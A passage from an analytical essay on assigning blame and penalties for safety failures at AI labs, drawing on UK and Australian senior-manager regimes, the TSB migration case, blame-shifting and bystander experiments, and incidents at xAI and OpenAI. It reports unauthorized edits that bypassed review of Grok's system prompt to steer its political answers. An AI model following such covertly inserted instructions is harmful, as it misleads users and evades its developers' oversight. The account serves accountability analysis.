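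Under the version that Parliament passed in 2013, the regulator would have had to prove only the first three elements. The manager would then have been guilty of misconduct unless she could satisfy the regulator that she had taken reasonable steps. Parliament dropped this plan in 2016, before the regulators had used it against anyone. Section 25 of the Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Misconduct* (2016), requires the regulator to prove the fourth element as well, that the manager did not take reasonable steps.

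The government was preparing to extend the regime from banks to almost all financial firms, many of them small. It argued that a reversed burden of proof would be disproportionate for their managers. Opponents of the original plan had also objected to making people prove their innocence.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose the chief operating officer says she asked her deputy every month whether the screening was working, but nobody took minutes and the deputy has since left. She would probably have lost under the 2013 version, but under the current law the regulator would have to prove that she hadn't asked, or that asking was not enough. Both versions set the same standard of behaviour, and a manager with good records is safer under either.

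### Reasonable steps

The law does not list any steps that will always be enough. The PRA and the FCA have each published guidance on what they consider, and both commit to judging managers by the circumstances at the time, without hindsight.

The regulators consider what the manager knew and what she should have known, so she can't protect herself by avoiding bad news. If the bank's auditors had reported in January that nobody was monitoring the screening, the chief operating officer could hardly claim in March that she didn't know because she hadn't read the report.

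The chief operating officer of a large bank may delegate. She can't inspect every software update, and the regulators don't expect her to. They consider whether she chose somebody with the necessary skill, seniority and time, and whether she kept supervising the work. She should know who approves updates to the payment system and have a way to check whether the approvals are sound.

A senior manager who asks questions but ignores the answers has not done enough. The guidance covers whether she followed up problems, obtained useful information about her area and challenged explanations that did not make sense. If her deputy told her that the number of screened payments had halved because of the holidays, she might reasonably accept that in August but not in October.

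A manager should also take reasonable steps to give her area enough staff and money, including for the people who check others' work. She may not control the budget, but she would have a better defence if she had asked for two more testers and the board had refused, especially if she had told the board what might go wrong and held back updates that her staff had no time to test.

The PRA also considers whether competing demands limited what a manager could do, and whether she set her priorities after properly assessing the risks. She could therefore defend postponing work on the screening to deal with a more dangerous fault, but would have more trouble defending a delay meant only to meet a launch date.

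Managers who are new to a role get some allowance. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS12/26* (2026) confirms that its guidance takes into account how long someone has been in the role and how quickly they could have acted. An executive who took over payments two days before the update would be in a much stronger position than one who had run them for two years.

Before the current regime began, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the predecessor of today's regulators, fined John Pottage, who ran the Swiss bank UBS's UK wealth management business, because it thought he had been too slow to order a broad review of the business's controls. He challenged the decision before a tribunal and won in 2012. According to the extracts in Citibank's newsletter, the tribunal concluded that he had done what a new chief executive should, and that he had taken reasonable steps before July 2007 by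 dealing with problems as they arose.

A&O Shearman's *Former Chief Executive of bank fined for failing to take "reasonable steps"* counted only three successful actions between March 2016 and mid-2024 against senior managers for breaking the current regime's conduct rules. Only two of those dealt with reasonable steps. One concerned a former chief executive, Mr Hunter, who had at various times also done some or all of the work of the chief risk officer and the chief financial officer. The other concerned Carlos Abarca and has more in common with a product launch at an AI lab.

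### The TSB migration

Abarca was chief information officer of TSB, a UK bank with about 5.2 million customers. TSB had once belonged to Lloyds and still used Lloyds' computer systems. After the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB, the two banks planned to move TSB to a new version of Sabadell's platform, which Sabadell's IT subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run.

TSB made the move over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data arrived intact, but many customers couldn't use online, mobile or telephone banking, and branch technology also failed. The disruption affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully resolve it until 10 December. Going back was practically impossible, because TSB had given up its right to stay on the Lloyds systems.

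The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) to Abarca is mainly about a letter SABIS sent him on 5 April 2018, expressing confidence in the platform. SABIS depended on 85 other suppliers, and the day before the letter it had asked the four it considered critical to confirm that they were ready. Three had replied by the time it sent the letter, and SABIS did not expect any difficulty with the last. Some tests still had to take place, but SABIS felt "comfortable" that they would reveal no cause for concern.

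Abarca relied on this letter when he told the board that SABIS was ready. Each member of TSB's executive committee had to sign a statement that their part of the business was prepared. The statements were identical, except that Abarca's had an extra paragraph saying that SABIS had confirmed it would meet its obligations and that he was satisfied the confirmation could be relied upon. The board received a 972-page memorandum recommending the move, but none of its papers included the letter.

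The PRA decided that Abarca had relied on the letter too heavily. It was partly a statement of what SABIS hoped would happen, and all but one of the confirmations came with a list of tasks or tests still to finish. Abarca knew that some of the work was incomplete. He had almost two weeks between the letter and the board's decision on 18 April to ask for an updated version. SABIS completed its remaining tests on 17 April, the date on his own statement. He also didn't check whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' claims or simply passed them on.

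He had earlier warnings too. TSB had already moved a few services, including its mobile app and cash machines, and had problems with all of them. In October 2017, Abarca and other executives reported that testing had missed some of the faults and that recovery had sometimes been too slow. That month the board also heard that TSB still did not understand the risks in SABIS's services and suppliers. The PRA thought Abarca should have responded to these problems by having TSB formally reassess whether SABIS could do the job.

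The tribunal was more lenient with Pottage, allowing him to deal with problems one at a time. The two decisions may still be consistent, because Pottage was new, whereas Abarca had been in his post for two and a half years and was about to approve something irreversible. But Abarca settled, so no tribunal examined whether the PRA's view of reasonable steps was right.

Many other people contributed to the decision. Risk staff and internal auditors gave the board their opinions, and outside consultants wrote more than 40 reports. The immediate technical causes were faults in configuration, capacity and coding. The PRA did not work out Abarca's share of the disruption. TSB's own documents made him responsible for designing and managing the migration and for the relationship with SABIS, and made him the owner of the risk that the move would disrupt services. The PRA compared his conduct with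 these responsibilities and concluded that it "fell outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his position.

The PRA found that his failings had contributed significantly to the disruption, but it did not find that a better check would have prevented it. It acknowledged that he had been instrumental in postponing the migration in 2017 and had believed that it would go ahead only when everything was ready. It did not find that he had acted dishonestly or recklessly.

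The PRA based the fine on his income, starting with 15% of the £777,357 he had earned in the tax year before the breach ended, which came to £116,600. It made no adjustment for his cooperation and clean record, or for deterrence, and then took off 30% because he had settled early. He paid £81,620, or 10.5% of that year's income.

The regulators had penalised the bank separately in December 2022. TSB paid the PRA and FCA a total of £48.65 million, according to Credit Connect's *Former TSB Executive fined over Senior Manager conduct rule breach* (2023). The PRA's share was £18.9 million, reduced from £27 million on settlement, for TSB's failure to manage SABIS with due skill, care and diligence.

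The case against Abarca relied on Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2, not the duty of responsibility. That rule requires a senior manager to take reasonable steps to ensure that his part of the business complies with regulatory requirements. The difference probably mattered little, because the duty would also have required proof that TSB had broken a requirement in Abarca's area, and the PRA had already established that in its case against the bank.

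The decision leaves open the harder question of whether a senior manager could be liable for the misconduct of people who worked under him. The PRA did not have to consider it because, as the law firm Macfarlanes observed, its findings were about what Abarca himself did, above all the assurance he gave the board.

### How the pay rules differ

The fine went to the regulator and was separate from anything TSB might have decided about Abarca's bonus. Bonuses come under the PRA's remuneration rules, which apply mainly to material risk takers, the staff whose work can significantly affect a bank's risks. Senior managers are normally among them. The bank applies these rules, so its remuneration committee makes the decision.

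The Prudential Regulation Authority does not want banks to stop at the people directly to blame. After a material failure of risk management or misconduct, it expects them to consider reducing the pay of three groups:

- employees who knew about the problem, or could reasonably have been expected to know, and did not take adequate steps to deal with it;
- those who "by virtue of their role or seniority could be deemed indirectly responsible" or accountable, including the senior staff who set the firm's culture and strategy;
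- those whose role or seniority in control functions, such as risk and audit, could make them responsible for weaknesses there.

Most of this was already in the guidance before October 2025, as an A&O Shearman article on the original proposals shows. The regulators wrote the pay rules before the Senior Managers Regime existed, and were concerned that the two did not work together well enough. In November 2024 they consulted on linking the two more closely, and on 15 October 2025 they published their final policy in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025). The current guidance took effect the next day.

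The main addition is a binding rule, 11.4A, which requires a bank to set specific criteria for adjusting pay (Prudential Regulation Authority, 2025). The criteria must cover cases where a material risk taker's role or seniority makes it reasonable to hold them responsible for a risk or failing. Lewis Silkin (2025), another law firm, describes this as making banks consider pay adjustments "up the management chain". A bank must therefore consider applying the criteria to senior people, but it does not have to reduce anyone's pay in a particular case.

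A second change requires banks to consider senior managers' performance in their own areas when setting their variable pay. This includes how well the managers have dealt with any concerns the PRA has raised. A manager who ignored a PRA warning could then earn a smaller bonus even if nothing went wrong.

After a serious incident, the PRA expects the remuneration committee to receive relevant evidence, which could include a review of who was responsible, whether directly or through seniority or oversight. People under investigation must have a chance to respond. While the investigation continues, the bank should stop their awards from vesting so that it can still reduce them through malus.

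A bank must defer part of a highly paid senior manager's bonus for at least four years. The bonus must remain subject to clawback for at least seven years, and the bank can extend this period to ten during an investigation.

A senior banker could lose part of her bonus even if no regulator could prove that she had failed to take reasonable steps. Under the guidance, indirect responsibility is a reason to consider a reduction, and having taken reasonable steps is not a complete defence. But the bank can consider how culpable or close to the incident each person was when it sets the amounts. An executive with a good defence might lose 5% of her bonus while the colleague who caused the problem loses all of his.

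Under the same guidance, a bank may reduce the bonus pool for the whole firm or for the relevant units when a failure of risk management was collective or pervasive. It may also reduce the awards of particular people. UK banks can thus combine all three answers, and the invented lab's board could do the same without first choosing a theory of blame.

The reforms of October 2025 also exempted more people from some of the rules. As Lewis Silkin explains, a bank could previously disapply certain pay rules only for material risk takers whose variable pay was no more than £44,000. It can now do so for any whose total pay is no more than £660,000, if no more than 33% of that is variable. An executive who earns £600,000, including a bonus of £150,000, qualifies for the exemption. Her bank need not defer any of her bonus, so there may be no unpaid bonus to reduce through malus, and the minimum clawback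 period for a bonus paid at once is only one year. The PRA took almost five years to reach its decision on TSB's failure, so a decision in a similar case could easily come after the clawback period has ended.

### Joint accountability in Australia

Australia makes a pay cut compulsory after a breach. Its Financial Accountability Regime has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and pension funds since March 2025. APRA administers it with the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, which regulates companies and markets. Directors and senior executives, known as accountable persons, must act honestly and with due skill and care, deal openly with the regulators, and take reasonable steps to prevent material breaches of certain laws and serious damage to the firm's financial standing.

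If two or more accountable persons hold the same responsibility, Australian law makes them jointly accountable for it, and none of them can avoid accountability by saying that another was dealing with the problem. UK regulators take a broadly similar view of senior managers who share a responsibility, but firms sometimes divide it instead. TSB split its outsourcing duties between Abarca and another senior manager, and Abarca took the relationship with SABIS. With a clean split, each person knows exactly what to look after, but a problem can go unnoticed at the boundary between their duties. Joint accountability gives both executives a reason to check for such problems.

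An Australian firm must generally defer at least 40% of an accountable person's variable pay for at least four years. If the person breaches an accountability obligation, the firm must cut their variable pay in proportion to the breach, to zero if necessary. The firm decides what is proportionate, so one board could cut 10% and another 50% for the same breach, but both would have to cut something.

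In Australia, an accountable person's pay is cut only if that person breached their obligations, while UK banks must also consider people who were only indirectly responsible. The Australian rule therefore applies to fewer people, though it is stricter about the result. A pay cut also matters more in Australia, because regulators there can disqualify an accountable person but generally can't fine one just for breaching these obligations.

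| Rule | What someone must establish | Who decides | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2 | The manager did not take reasonable steps to make his or her area comply | Regulator | Fine or other sanction |
| UK duty of responsibility | The firm broke a requirement in the manager's area, and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent or stop it | Regulator | Fine or other sanction |
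| UK pay rules | A material failure occurred, and the employee was responsible directly or through role or seniority | Employer | Employer must consider a pay cut |
| Australian regime | The accountable person breached an accountability obligation | Employer on pay, regulators on disqualification | Employer must cut variable pay |

### Reform in the UK

The UK is making its regime cheaper to run while keeping the duty of responsibility. In July 2025, the Treasury and both regulators opened consultations on a first set of changes and on the legislation needed for a second set. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *CP18/25* (2025) covered only changes that the PRA could make without new legislation. The final rules for the first set came out on 22 April 2026, and most took effect two days later.

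The changes mostly concern paperwork and temporary cover. When a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, someone else can now do the job without approval as long as the firm applies for approval within 12 weeks. Previously the regulators had to decide within that time. The stand-in must now follow the senior managers' conduct rules. One respondent to the consultation argued that it was unreasonable to hold a temporary appointee to the same standard as a permanent one, and the Prudential Regulation Authority replied that its guidance on reasonable steps already took account of how long someone had been in the role. Firms can also submit updated statements of responsibilities every six months instead of after each change.

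The second phase goes further. The regulators published their proposals on 22 October 2026 and are consulting on them until 22 January 2027. They hope to issue final rules by the end of June 2027 and bring them into force about six months later, according to Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026). Much of the second phase depends on a Financial Services and Markets Bill that the government introduced in May 2026.

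The proposals would abolish the annual certification of less senior staff, which covers around 139,000 people, according to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026). Some senior managers, including the heads of internal audit and the chairs of several board committees, could start work once the firm had notified the regulators, without waiting for approval. The duty of responsibility would still apply to them. Firms would have to keep their statements of responsibilities and maps up to date, but would no longer have to submit revised versions. That could make it harder for a regulator to check whether a firm had assigned a responsibility before a failure or only added it to the documents afterwards.

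The regulators would also remove SMF18, the function Abarca held, and firms would have to give SMF18 holders' responsibilities to other senior managers. A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026) explains that, to help with this, the FCA would let managers rely more on delegation, layers of management and reporting systems to show they had met their obligations. Unless a bank gave its chief information officer another approved role, a failure like TSB's could then fall to a chief operating officer who had never seen the supplier's letter, and the regulator would have to decide whether she should have asked for it.

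## What happens when the penalty falls on named staff?

Suppose a researcher at the invented lab records a safety test as complete without running it, and a failure follows. The 20% collective cut would take $40,000 from him and from each of 399 colleagues who had nothing to do with the lie. Under an executive duty, the lab would look first at his head of department, who may have had good reason to trust the record. An individual penalty would take money only from him. He may also be the only person who knows that the test never happened, in which case nobody else could correct the record before the launch.

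Penalizing named staff can also create a much stronger incentive than a collective pay cut, because the lab doesn't have to wait for a failure. Suppose an employee falsifies a test record, which raises the chance of a failure by one percentage point. If he would lose $40,000 in a collective cut after a failure, the false record costs him an average of $400. If the lab instead checks one test record in five and takes $100,000 from anyone who has falsified one, he stands to lose an average of $20,000, even if the model never harms anybody. Since the penalty is for the lie, the lab doesn't need to work out his share of the blame for a failure.

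Penalizing named staff works less well for honest mistakes. An engineer who forgets to switch on a filter isn't thinking about a $100,000 penalty. The threat might make her more careful in general, but it can't deter a mistake she doesn't know she is making.

An individual penalty is fair only if the rule is clear enough for staff to know beforehand what will cost them money. "Test thoroughly" is too vague, but "no release until somebody has run all 12 tests" is clear enough. The person must also have known, or had good reason to know, that they were breaking the rule. For example, a researcher who reported a test as finished because their screen wrongly showed that it was has not lied.

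The penalty should also depend on whether staff had real power to act otherwise. If a manager told the researcher to fill in the form by six o'clock and run the test later, he might have been fired for refusing, so the lab should reduce his bonus by less, if at all. Before deciding, it should give him a fair hearing, which means telling him what it thinks he did, showing him the evidence, and letting him respond to someone who had no part in the launch. If the manager gave her instruction in person, it may come to light only at the hearing.

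### How one person ends up with the blame

Scapegoating means giving one person blame that belongs partly to others. It can happen without anybody planning it. After the hospital break-in, the engineer named in the filter's settings is the easiest person to blame, because the lab can prove she was the last to work on the part that failed.

The decisions that made her mistake more likely are harder to trace. Leadership picked a launch date. A manager left two jobs on the test team unfilled for months, and somebody moved the colleague who used to double-check the filter to another product. None of these decisions was explicitly about the filter, and several people probably contributed to each.

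A decision to understaff a test team can matter a great deal even when nobody can prove that it caused a particular failure. Suppose a full team misses 5% of filter mistakes and a team half the size misses 20%. Out of 100 mistakes, the smaller team lets 20 through, and the full team would have caught about 15 of those, or three-quarters. But an investigator looking at a single failure can't tell whether it is one of the 15 or one of the other five. The engineer's mistake is certain, so she is easier to penalise than whoever understaffed the team.

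The investigator may also work for the people who made the earlier decisions. Penalising the engineer lets them close the case quickly, but the next person in her job will have the same deadline and small test team.

### Delegating a harmful choice

A manager can also shift blame by letting someone else make the harmful choice. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested this with students in Zurich. In the main version of their experiment, 144 students played in groups of four, and each group shared 20 points, each worth three Swiss francs. One player, the decider, could give everybody five points or choose an unfair split, with nine points each for himself and a second player and one each for the other two. Or he could delegate the choice to the second player, who stood to gain just as much from the unfair split.

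The computer picked one of the other two players at random, and that player could spend one point to punish the others by taking away up to seven points in total. Before the pick, both players had said how they would respond to every possible course of events.

The table gives the average number of points they took after an unfair split. The last two rows come from separate versions of the game.

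| How the unfair split came about | Taken from the decider | Taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The decider chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The decider delegated and the second player chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The decider left the choice to a die | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| The decider could only be fair or delegate, and the second player chose it | 1.53 | 2.85 |

Delegating cut the decider's punishment by more than two-thirds. Total punishment hardly changed, but the delegate now bore about three-quarters of it. The punishers punished the decider lightly even though they knew he could have chosen the fair split.

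Many deciders took advantage of this. Only 17% delegated when nobody could punish them, but 56% did when somebody could. Those who delegated also ended up with the most points, an average of 5.93, against 4.80 for those who chose the fair split and 4.73 for those who chose the unfair one. In another version, where the students played ten rounds, the pattern of punishment stayed the same, and the share of deciders who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

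A decider who left the choice to the die lost more than twice as much as one who delegated to a person, though still less than one who chose the unfair split himself. Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that people assign blame according to how much each player's move made the bad outcome more likely, and don't blame chance. This measure predicted the punishments better than measures based on unequal outcomes or unkind intentions.

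By the same measure, an executive who sets a tight deadline can be about as responsible as the engineer who skips a check to meet it. Suppose such deadlines are rare, and engineers skip the check before 5% of ordinary launches but before 50% of rushed ones. The executive raises the chance of a skipped check by 45 percentage points, and the engineer who then skips it raises the chance by the remaining 50. But dividing the blame this way requires knowing how much the deadline raised the chance of a skipped check, and a lab may never have measured that.

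The delegate in Zurich could have chosen the fair split by giving up four points, but an engineer whose manager tells her to launch on Friday with whatever tests she can finish may have no safe option. People might still blame her. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) describes an experiment in which some intermediaries could choose only between two unfair outcomes. Recipients punished these intermediaries more than they did when the decider picked an unfair outcome directly. This increase did not occur when the intermediary merely triggered a random draw. A lab that wants to spare people who had no real choice will therefore have to check deliberately what options each person had, because colleagues and outsiders may not do so by instinct.

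Having someone else announce a decision is a less promising way to avoid blame. In Garofalo and Rott's experiment in *Shifting blame*, recipients punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more heavily when the spokesperson delivered the bad news and blame could be shifted.

If a lab penalises only the people who carried out the work, its managers have a reason to leave risky choices to their staff and to avoid asking what they chose. A duty on executives makes such delegation less attractive, because they must still check the work they delegate, as Carlos Abarca's fine over the TSB migration shows.

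### xAI's explanations for changes to Grok

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found a line in its system prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder who led engineering, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone for confirmation. He said this person had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He also said that Musk was not involved and that "the system is working as it should".

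eWeek reports that Babuschkin acknowledged code reviewers had missed the change, so the employee was not the only person who could have stopped it. xAI removed the line after users complained, so the safeguard that worked was public access to the prompt. Babuschkin did not name the employee and said that "people make mistakes". But he mentioned the person's former employer, which had no obvious bearing on why the reviewers missed the line.

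A second unapproved change followed three months later. On 14 May, Grok began telling users about claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when they had asked about something else. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes the company's explanation in full. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed the company's review process.

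xAI announced that it would:

- publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where anyone could comment on changes;
- add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review;
- set up a team to respond at any hour to bad answers that automated systems had missed.

xAI promised new checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review, so at least one employee could evidently do so that morning. The February incident had already shown that a harmful instruction could reach users, which gave managers three months' warning that their controls were weak.

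Whoever made the May change may well have deserved a penalty, because getting around a review looks deliberate. But xAI did not say in its statement whether that person acted alone or on someone's instructions. The company also did not say what happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. If xAI penalised only the person who changed the prompt, the people responsible for the review process would have lost nothing, although they had more power to prevent a third incident.

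The new checks were also hard for outsiders to verify. In July 2025, members of Congress asked xAI which ones it had put in place, according to the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025).

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI confirmed on 1 October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The dismissals show how colleagues may interpret a sanction when the reasons aren't public, although they were not pay penalties for a safety failure.

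The dismissals followed a leak inquiry. On 1 September, the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI suspected the three of passing secrets about its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of them had set their messages to Greenblatt on the encrypted app Signal to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

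OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they did so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. The company denies that it fired them for raising safety concerns. It has not published details of the violations and says it generally keeps employment matters private.

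The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company, and believe OpenAI punished them for their safety work and contact with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says OpenAI objected to how much he talked to outside safety organisations, though he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from what he shared. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

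Wang says OpenAI gave a different reason in her case, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself wasn't the problem.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and OpenAI may have evidence that it has good reason not to publish. Its remaining staff still had to decide how to behave. They knew that the three had worked with outside evaluators, criticised the company in public, and lost their jobs. Korbak says former colleagues told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. This is second-hand evidence from someone with a stake in the dispute, but the reaction would make sense even for an employee who mostly believed OpenAI. If she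 thought there was a one in five chance that the three lost their jobs because of their contact with evaluators, she might stop answering evaluators' messages, since she had little to gain by answering and could lose her own job.

At the end of October, after the dismissals, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026). On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations to assess its safety work from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches it and isn't on a pre-approved list (HeadTopics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people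 who aren't on the list. Staff now have a clearer rule about whom they may talk to, but those not on the list can't discuss a concern with Apollo in any depth without OpenAI finding out.

A lab that cut people's pay in private would create similar uncertainty. Staff might hear that a researcher who had complained about the launch date had lost her bonus, and never learn that she had falsified a test. The lab could publish the rule she broke and what she did without naming her, but in a small team everyone would know who it was.

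### Would a higher threshold prevent scapegoating?

One way to protect staff is to penalise individuals only for concealment or recklessness. Recklessness here means knowingly taking a serious risk without good reason. Nobody would lose money for an honest mistake. Staff would also have less reason to keep quiet about incidents, since the person who discovers a mistake is often the one who made it.

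The table applies this threshold to the original hospital case.

| Person | What the lab can easily find | Would the threshold be met? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who set up the filter | Her name in the settings | Only if she knew that it left a route open and told nobody |
| Researcher who skipped the test | A missing result | Yes if he recorded the test as done, probably not if he openly reported skipping it |
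| Policy reviewer who let the model through | An approval with no second review | Probably, if he knew that the rule applied and had no good reason to ignore it |
| Executive who approved the launch date | A date in a calendar | Possibly, if she knew that tests were unlikely to finish in time and refused to delay |

The engineer was the easiest to identify but is the least likely to meet the threshold. The policy reviewer and the executive probably knew more about the risk they were taking, so a lab that applied the threshold carefully would question them more closely than her.

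People can still disagree about who acted in good faith. In its statement on the dismissals, quoted in Financial Express, OpenAI promises to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, and the researchers say they acted in good faith. Disappearing messages could look like concealment, and Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited them as a reason for the dismissals. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't its only reason. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice". He wants companies to write clear rules for contact with auditors, which could have settled this point beforehand.

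A high threshold also leaves many failures without any individual penalty. The February change to Grok might not meet it, since the employee reportedly thought the new line would help. The May change probably would, if somebody deliberately bypassed the review. Nothing OpenAI has published about the GPT-4o update suggests that anyone hid a problem. Whether the launch was reckless depends on how seriously the decision-makers should have taken the testers' vague doubts.

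Scapegoating can happen even when everyone who loses money deserves to. Suppose two engineers and two executives at the invented lab all knew that the filter had a gap and ignored it. The engineers discussed it in writing, while the executives discussed it over lunch. Investigators who start with the written messages will find the engineers, correctly conclude that they were reckless, and perhaps stop there. A threshold protects people who are wrongly accused, but it would not help investigators find the executives they overlooked.

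The lab could reduce this bias by having investigators start with the people who made the earliest decisions, such as setting the schedule and choosing how many testers to hire, and apply the same threshold to them. In the hospital case, investigators would first interview whoever approved the launch date before any test results came in.

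## Does naming who is responsible make people more careful?

Suppose twenty people at the invented lab can open the filter's settings. One of them, an engineer, notices that the filter seems to be off in the interface that other companies use. She may say nothing because she thinks speaking up will not matter, since somebody has probably reported it already or leadership will launch anyway. Or she may think speaking up would matter but feel less guilty about staying silent because the other nineteen are silent too.

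Naming who is responsible counters one form of diffusion of responsibility better than another. If a lab makes one of twenty employees answer for a filter's settings, she can't easily share the guilt with the other nineteen or assume that one of them has spoken up. But she may still believe that leadership will launch regardless of what she says, and if she is right, naming her won't help.

### A seizure over the intercom

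Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, ran the best-known experiment on diffusion of responsibility. They invited students at New York University to discuss personal problems over an intercom, each in a separate room. Every voice except the real participant's was a recording. In one recording, a student mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later began to stammer, choke and ask for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the participant could not know what the others were doing. They timed how long the participant took to leave the room and tell someone.

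The main comparison involved 52 women, who differed in how many other people they thought could hear the victim.

| Who the participant thought was listening | Participants | Reported the seizure before his microphone cut out | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only herself | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| Herself and one other | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Herself and four others | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

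Everyone who thought she was the only listener eventually reported the seizure, but only 62% of those who thought four others were listening did.

Darley and Latané gave three possible reasons: several listeners share the duty to help, they share any blame for doing nothing, and each can assume that somebody else has already acted. The experiment can't show which reason mattered most. When asked, participants said the other listeners had not affected what they did. Many of those who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands or sweating palms and asked whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. Darley and Latané thought these women were still undecided about whether to help when the experiment ended.

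Participants had some reason to assume that someone else would act. If there had really been four other listeners, each with the same 31% chance of reporting the seizure in time, the chance that all four would fail to report it was 0.69⁴, or about 23%. Only then would a participant's own report have made the difference. The victim's chance of getting at least one report from five listeners would have been 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%, almost the same as with a single listener. But he would have waited longer, since Darley and Latané calculated that he had about a 50% chance of help within 45 seconds from a single listener and no chance from a group of five. A lab that asked five people to watch for faults might receive reports of roughly as many faults as it would from one person, but receive them later.

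Each group had only 13 women, so the exact figures of 85% (11 women) and 31% (4 women) deserve little weight. The New York Times story that prompted the research was also inaccurate. It reported in 1964 that 38 people watched the murder of Kitty Genovese without helping. According to *Bystander apathy*, the psychologists Manning, Levine and Collins drew wide attention to the story's errors in 2007, but emphasised that these did not invalidate the experiments.

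### When one person can spoil everyone's work

In an emergency, one person's help is often enough. Many safety precautions work the other way round, because a single hole in a filter lets attackers in however careful everybody else has been. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, created a similar situation with 252 people in Bonn, mostly students. Of these, 124 decided alone whether to take €10 and have a mouse gassed, or take nothing and let it live. The other 128 made the same choice in groups of eight, and each group had eight mice. If even one person took the money, all eight mice died. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died anyway, but participants learned this only afterwards.)

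Of the people deciding alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Every group included someone who took it, so all 128 of the groups' mice died. A second experiment found a larger difference. Participants could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer, and a group's €120 donation went ahead only if all eight members gave up their money. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups.

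Falk and colleagues explain this by participants' beliefs about whether their own choice decides the outcome. In a group of eight, one person's refusal prevents the harm only if the other seven also refuse. A participant who cares only about consequences therefore takes the €10 if how much the harm would bother her, multiplied by the chance that the others all refuse, is no more than how much she would enjoy the money. Deciding alone, she refuses if the harm would bother her twice as much as the money would please her. In a group, if she thinks there is a 1/4 chance that the others will all refuse, she refuses only if the harm would bother her more than four times as much as the money would please her.

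Participants who thought they were less likely to be pivotal took the money more often. But the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, and selfish people may expect others to be selfish. Participants might also have talked themselves into feeling powerless as an excuse for taking the money. To check for this, Falk and colleagues asked 87 uninvolved people to predict what groups in the charity experiment would do. Their average estimate was close to the participants' own, which is evidence against such excuses but doesn't rule out that selfish people expected more selfishness than generous people did.

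A version in which 240 people chose in turn gives better evidence. Each person could see what earlier members of the group had done, and nobody could choose their place in the order. About a third of people kept the money when the donation was still intact, compared with about 95% when someone had already destroyed it. This result doesn't fully separate the two causes of diffusion, because knowing that someone else has already kept the money may also ease the guilt. Neither Falk's experiments nor the one with the seizure measured guilt directly. The evidence that people act worse when they think their choice won't matter is therefore stronger than the evidence that they act worse because they feel less guilty.

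When people repeated the charity game after learning what had happened to their group's donation, the share keeping the money rose by 12.5 percentage points in groups that chose simultaneously but hardly changed among people deciding alone. In the version with turns, the person who went first kept the money 43.3% of the time in the first round, about as often as people deciding alone, and 76.7% of the time in the second. These figures are rough because only 30 people went first. Falk and colleagues suggest that some of them hoped to set an example, or didn't want to be the one who destroyed the donation, until they saw that it would probably fail anyway. An engineer who keeps her own part of a filter in order while other teams leave holes in theirs might also give up after a while, even if her name is on her part.

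In the mouse experiment, about 18% of participants who were certain that their choice would make no difference still refused the money. A lab could try to hire people like this, but it would be unwise to rely on having enough of them.

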